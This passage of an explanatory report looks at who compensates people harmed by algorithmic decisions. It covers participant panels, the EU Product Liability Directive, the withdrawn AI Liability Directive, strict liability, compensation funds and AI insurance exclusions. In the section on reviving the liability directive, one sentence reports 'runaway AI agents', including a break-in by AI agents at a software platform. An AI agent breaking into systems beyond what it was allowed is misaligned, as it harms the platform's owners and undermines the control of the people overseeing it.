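Idaho now has a more direct arrangement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps both sides carry out the settlement, and required her to communicate with people who use the services. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), members of a participants' group asked her for clear communication, a listening tour of the state and a working group that included people with disabilities speaking for themselves. She agreed, but she reports to the judge, and the participants have no vote on the new tool.

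If a city drew a panel of 15 welfare recipients at random to advise on its welfare model, and 7 percent of recipients were under 27, it could expect about one young member. The group with the least data would then also have the least say. The city could reserve places for young people and for those it had wrongly investigated, and add caseworkers who would use the scores. It would also have to pay members for their time and give them an expert of their own, since few members could question a vendor's test report without one.

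A panel's powers matter as much as its membership. Colorado's attorney general must consult consumer advocates and companies about his rules and hold a public hearing, but nobody outside a Colorado company has a say in whether it buys a particular tool. A panel could have the right to receive a written answer, to delay a purchase until the vendor supplies certain evidence, or to veto the purchase. The case for a veto is strongest where people can't go elsewhere, as with welfare, and weaker where the panel's members would mainly be deciding for others. An elected council may also reasonably object that nobody chose the panel.

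Critics of participation warn that an institution may consult people mainly to make a decision look fair. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, about the Smart Check model described earlier. According to MIT Technology Review's 2025 account, the council objected to the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot. If the council had approved, the city could have cited its support, but the model would have been just as biased. A panel's consent is evidence only that its members accept a plan, so a regulator shouldn't count it as evidence that the system works.

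A veto would have spared the applicants whom the pilot wrongly flagged, but it would also have kept the city from finding the model's faults. With the power to set conditions, the council could have let the city run the model on new applications only if its scores were not used in decisions and caseworkers investigated a random sample without seeing them.

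## Liability and insurance when fault cannot be shown

Winning an appeal can change a decision, but it doesn't pay for harm already done. Someone who wants compensation usually has to sue, and the court will expect evidence that may not exist.

Suppose a hospital in an EU country uses a model that warns staff of sepsis. One night it raises no alert for a patient with an infection. Staff notice the sepsis six hours later, and she loses a leg. In an ordinary negligence claim, she has to prove that she suffered damage, that someone was at fault, and that the fault caused the damage.

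A patient whose sepsis the model missed can easily show damage, but fault is harder to prove. If the hospital set the model to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, it misses 40 in every 100 when it works as intended, so one missed case doesn't show that anyone was careless. The patient would have to show that a careful vendor's model would have caught more. If nobody has validated the model on that hospital's patients, she has no figure for its performance there to compare with that standard.

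To prove causation, she must show that an alert would have saved her leg. If staff act promptly on half of all alerts, and prompt treatment saves the leg in 60 percent of such cases, the probability is

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

A court that requires causation to be "more likely than not" would reject her claim and the claims of everyone else in her position, even though an alert would have saved three in ten of these people.

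A refused loan applicant can't even show that the bank made a mistake, because nobody will learn whether she would have repaid.

The cost of proving fault can also deter victims from suing. The European Commission warned of this in the memorandum to its *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a proposal it has since withdrawn, because AI's complexity and opacity can make fault "difficult or prohibitively expensive" to prove.

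### Software as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, and the preamble to the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the pre-signature text of the same law, specifies that this covers AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It also treats a product as new when an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially, so a vendor can't rely on the old law indefinitely for a model it keeps substantially updating.

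A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm or a sepsis warning, the court must consider whether it failed to prevent it. A vendor can't avoid liability just by listing every possible failure in the manual.

The patient no longer has to show that the vendor was careless, but she does have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. To do that, she needs some idea of how well such a model should perform.

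### The patient's claim under Articles 9 and 10

Under Article 9, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. Her medical record might be enough to do this, since it shows when her symptoms began and that there was no alert. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also make the vendor compile a new document from evidence it already has, such as a table of missed cases at each hospital, but Article 9 does not require the vendor to run a new study.

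Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It also sets out when the court must presume some of this in the claimant's favour.

| Provision | What she must establish | What the court presumes | How it could fail her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The vendor failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | Defect | The vendor hands over everything it has, which is very little |
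| 10(2)(b) | The model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The vendor followed the rules, or they don't apply yet |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | A missed case looks like normal operation |
| 10(3) | The model is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | She has not established a defect |
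| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | No data show what is likely |

The second route depends on other laws. In the preamble, lawmakers give the example of a product that lacks legally required logs of its operation. The AI Act requires such logs for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that duty for medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the patient would need to find a breach of another safety rule.

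Article 10(4) was written for cases like hers. It applies when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and lawmakers give machine learning as an example. She has to argue that the difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them or explain how the model works. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand.

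Suppose the vendor advertised that the model catches 60 percent of cases, but the disclosed records show that it caught 35 percent at her hospital. This gap is good evidence that a defect is likely. The court could then presume the causal link under Article 10(3), because losing a leg to late treatment is a typical harm from a failed sepsis warning. The vendor may rebut either presumption, for example by showing that staff ignored nearly every alert that month. But if the defect and the staff's delay both contributed to the harm, the vendor still owes her the full amount.

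Suppose the hospital's records are so incomplete that the model may have caught anywhere from 45 to 75 percent of cases, and the court decides that the public is entitled to expect 60. The patient can't show that a defect is likely, so she loses. Article 10(4) helps when evidence exists but is too technical for a claimant to use, and helps much less when nobody has the evidence.

Lawmakers would let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Because copies of a software version are identical, one patient's successful claim could spare patients elsewhere from having to prove the defect again, although a vendor could argue that each hospital's alert settings make a difference.

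### A defence for undiscoverable defects

Article 11 gives the vendor a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A vendor that left a claim untested can't use this defence if running the model silently for three months would have revealed the fault, because the standard is what science could discover, not what the vendor checked. If the claim could not be validated because no available data could have revealed the fault, the vendor may owe nothing.

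Courts will have to decide which defects count as discoverable. Researchers could learn what happens to untreated patients by randomly withholding treatment, but no ethics committee would allow it. A vendor might argue that a defect was undiscoverable if only such a trial could have revealed it.

The defence depends on what was known throughout the period when the manufacturer controlled the product, including any time it could still supply updates, so a vendor can't rely only on what scientists knew on the day of sale. Countries may also remove the defence for specific kinds of product if doing so is proportionate and serves the public interest. Medical AI would be a reasonable candidate, since patients can't protect themselves against a fault that experts can't find.

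### Why a refused loan falls outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Its preamble says that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not "by themselves" lead to liability.

Under the directive, someone can claim the cost of recovering family photographs that a faulty app wiped. She can't claim the €3,600 she loses if a welfare office's model wrongly stops her benefit of €900 a month for four months, and she generally can't claim for a job or loan that a model wrongly refused her.

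A narrow exception covers people whom a decision makes ill. Someone who develops medically recognised depression after losing her income might claim for the illness and the losses it causes. She would still have to show that the software lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and courts may be reluctant to apply that standard to a benefit calculation.

Other laws still apply, including data protection, anti-discrimination and national negligence law. But the directive's help with proof does not extend to claims under those laws, so most people harmed by the systems in welfare, hiring and credit have to bring their claims without it.

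### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), it covered fault-based claims against providers, developers and users of AI for "any type of damage covered by national law". That could include discrimination, and the Commission noted that the directive might also apply to claims against the state.

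Under the proposed EU rules, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached a duty of care. A second presumption would have linked the defendant's fault to what the AI system did. *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022) explains that the claimant would first have had to establish fault, meaning the breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.

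If a bank had broken a legal duty to check its data for gaps, then refused an applicant from a group the data barely covered, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the refusal. The applicant would still have had to show that the refusal caused her a loss that national law recognises. If the bank had met every duty but still couldn't know whether its model was sound, the court would have had no fault on which to base the presumption.

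The proposal would therefore have helped most where an organisation was careless and the claimant couldn't trace the consequences. It would have done little for people harmed by a system nobody could validate, unless using such a system was itself a breach of duty. A law requiring users to justify a system before deploying it, as some scholars propose, would create that duty.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Two months later, Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

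### The argument over reviving it

Members of the European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, saying people would hold the charger's manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that those who want more regulation are living on "a completely different planet".

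*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal for the Commission, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, had made the opposing argument in an interview shortly before, saying that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

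Benifei's point answers Kokalari well, especially since the EU has postponed much of the Act. The charger comparison is weaker, because the Product Liability Directive already covers AI that injures someone or damages their home. The gap is in economic loss and discrimination that involve no physical injury or damage.

The loudest calls for a new law also concern a different problem, that of runaway AI agents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents involving agents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face. Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development. Lawmakers who write a liability act for runaway agents could easily leave out people refused a benefit or a loan.

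A 2025 draft opinion from the European Parliament's internal market committee called the AI Liability Directive "premature and unnecessary", criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical cases, and warned that investors who fund lawsuits would burden small firms, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. The complaint about hypothetical cases is fair but partly circular, because if people can't prove AI caused their harm, there will be few real court cases to use as evidence.

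### Strict liability

A legislature could adopt full strict liability, under which whoever operates or supplies a system pays for the harm it causes, without proof of fault or defect. A study published by the European Parliament in July 2025 found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and called for a dedicated strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance in 2022 but postponed the decision. In its consultation, citizens, consumer groups and academics had strongly supported the idea, while most businesses that responded thought it disproportionate.

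Strict liability is attractive for systems that nobody has validated, because ignorance stops being an excuse. Suppose a company gains B from each decision its system makes, the chance of a harmful mistake is q, and each mistake costs the victim L. If the company pays for every mistake, using the system is profitable only when

B > qL.

If the company gains €2 per decision and loses €3,600 per mistake, the system pays for itself only if the share of harmful decisions, q, is below 1 in 1,800. A company that doesn't know q risks its own money, so it has a reason to find out.

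This works only if victims file claims. If one in 50 does, the system stays profitable for the company until one decision in 36 is harmful. Many people won't know that a system harmed them, and others will have lost too little to hire a lawyer. If a pricing model overcharges 100,000 people by €40 each, the total is €4 million, but hardly anyone will sue for €40. Group lawsuits help when somebody can identify the victims, but they may be impossible when a hiring tool wrongly rejects people who never hear why.

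Strict liability can also discourage useful systems, because the vendor pays for a system's failures without getting credit for the harm the system prevents. Suppose 50 patients would lose a limb without a sepsis model, and the model saves 30 of them. If the law makes the vendor pay for the 20 it missed, the vendor could go bankrupt, while a hospital that never bought a model would owe nothing for all 50. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the vendor pay only when patients do worse than they would have without the model, but courts would lack the evidence to make that comparison.

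Strict liability is better suited to harm that a system actively causes and that people can easily recognise, such as stopping a payment the claimant was owed. It is less suited to failed warnings and refused loans.

### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay people even if no company is found liable. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to use or create such schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", for victims of defective products who have nobody left to sue. Some countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. A fund for people whose benefits were wrongly stopped would need its own law, since the directive doesn't cover that loss.

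A no-fault fund could pay €1,500 to anyone whose benefits office stopped their payments because of a model's score and later restored them. Claimants would need to submit two documents and would not need a lawyer. The money could come from a levy on the offices that use these models.

A flat levy has poor deterrent effects, because it charges careful and careless offices the same. A levy based on each office's error rate would be better, but the error rate may be what nobody knows. The fund could deal with this by charging for the highest error rate that the evidence allows. Suppose an office stops 10,000 payments a year, and the records show only that between 2 and 12 percent of these stops are wrong. Its levy would be

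10,000 × 0.12 × €1,500 = €1.8 million.

If random checks then showed that at most 5 percent are wrong, the levy would fall to €750,000. The office would save over a million euros a year, which should easily pay for the checks.

A compensation fund can't identify the victims when outcomes stay hidden. If an experiment showed that 30 percent of refused applicants would have repaid, the fund could pay every refused applicant 30 percent of the usual loss from a wrongful refusal. But 70 percent of the recipients would have been correctly refused, and those wrongly refused would get less than a third of what they lost. The money would probably be better spent on improving lending decisions.

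### How an insurer sets a price

Companies that might have to pay compensation usually buy insurance. To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will arise and how much each will cost, multiplies the two, then adds an amount for expenses, profit and the risk that claims exceed the estimate. If a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a claim for €1 million, the annual premium before these additions is €1,000.

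If nobody has validated a company's AI system, its chance of a claim might be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and a reasonable premium could be anywhere from €100 to €10,000. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range, cap what it pays, or exclude AI from the policy. A high price can also drive away safer customers, leaving the insurer with those who have most reason to expect claims.

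Insurance is also harder to provide when many companies use the same model, because they can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies with the one in 1,000 risk above. If their failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 in any year is below one in 500. If they all use the same model, and it fails for either all of them or none, the insurer will usually have no claims but will owe €10 billion about once in 1,000 years. The average cost is the same in both cases, but no ordinary insurer could survive a €10 billion loss.

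According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has argued that insurers may be able to absorb one very large loss but can't easily price a mistake by an AI provider that produces "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, many business policies covered AI losses by default because they did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover, as they did with hacking losses about 20 years ago. Lyons says they are doing so because they have little loss history to price from, and because a badly adjusted AI inspection system can approve thousands of faulty products before anyone notices.

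The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, added three optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

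These standard exclusions have limited effect in hiring and welfare, because general liability policies mostly don't cover a lost job or benefit anyway. Berkley's wording reaches further, because it could stop a vendor from claiming on its professional errors policy when its tool wrongly rejects applicants. The standard definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create "content or responses", so a court may have to decide whether a risk score is a response.

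Insurers and policyholders are also likely to dispute what caused a loss. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft the instructions for a ladder and a customer falls off it, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and is therefore excluded. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that executives at the insurance broker Marsh have criticised broad exclusions for this reason. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", and his colleague Nick Studer said it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Their objection is sound, although Marsh earns money by arranging cover.

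Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects most kinds of policy to include one soon, though she thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead. Doyle said there had been "very limited claim activity to date", so insurers have few losses to learn from.

### Would compulsory insurance produce evidence?

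A government could require every organisation that uses AI for important decisions to carry insurance. Supporters hope insurers would then act as private inspectors, offering lower premiums to customers who test their systems. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to specific safety practices. But it cites research showing that cyber insurers have struggled to learn which security measures reduce losses, even after asking customers increasingly detailed questions.

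*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more sceptical of broadly requiring AI developers and users to buy insurance. It predicts that insurers would compete on price, make only some effort to estimate the risk, and otherwise "wait and see" what claims arrive. Many would probably also remove AI from their ordinary policies and sell the cover separately. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a more active approach, using records of AI agents' actions to estimate the losses that insurance contracts must cover. That could help where a record shows a costly mistake, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, but a record of a hiring tool's decisions doesn't show which rejected applicants would have done well.

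Like appeals, claims are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 1.2 million applicants in a year and three of them bring successful claims. The tool would look extremely safe to an insurer. But if employers interviewed 400 randomly chosen rejects and found that 40 should have been hired, they would estimate that the tool had wrongly rejected roughly 85,000 to 155,000 people, allowing for sampling error. A low premium could therefore be fair to the insurer even though the public could learn almost nothing about the tool from it.

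Compulsory insurance by itself would therefore mostly transfer risk rather than reduce it. It would ensure that a small vendor could pay an injured patient, and it might produce useful evidence about harms as visible as car crashes. But for hidden harms, insurers would have no losses to study and little reason to look for any. If they refused to sell the cover, the requirement would work as a ban, and insurers rather than legislators would decide which systems people could use.

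A legislature could make such a law more useful by making random checks a condition of cover. Insurers would enforce the checks by refusing to cover anyone who skipped them. Vendors and their customers would have to send the results to a public body, along with the number of decisions made and claims received, so that rival insurers and regulators could use this data as evidence.
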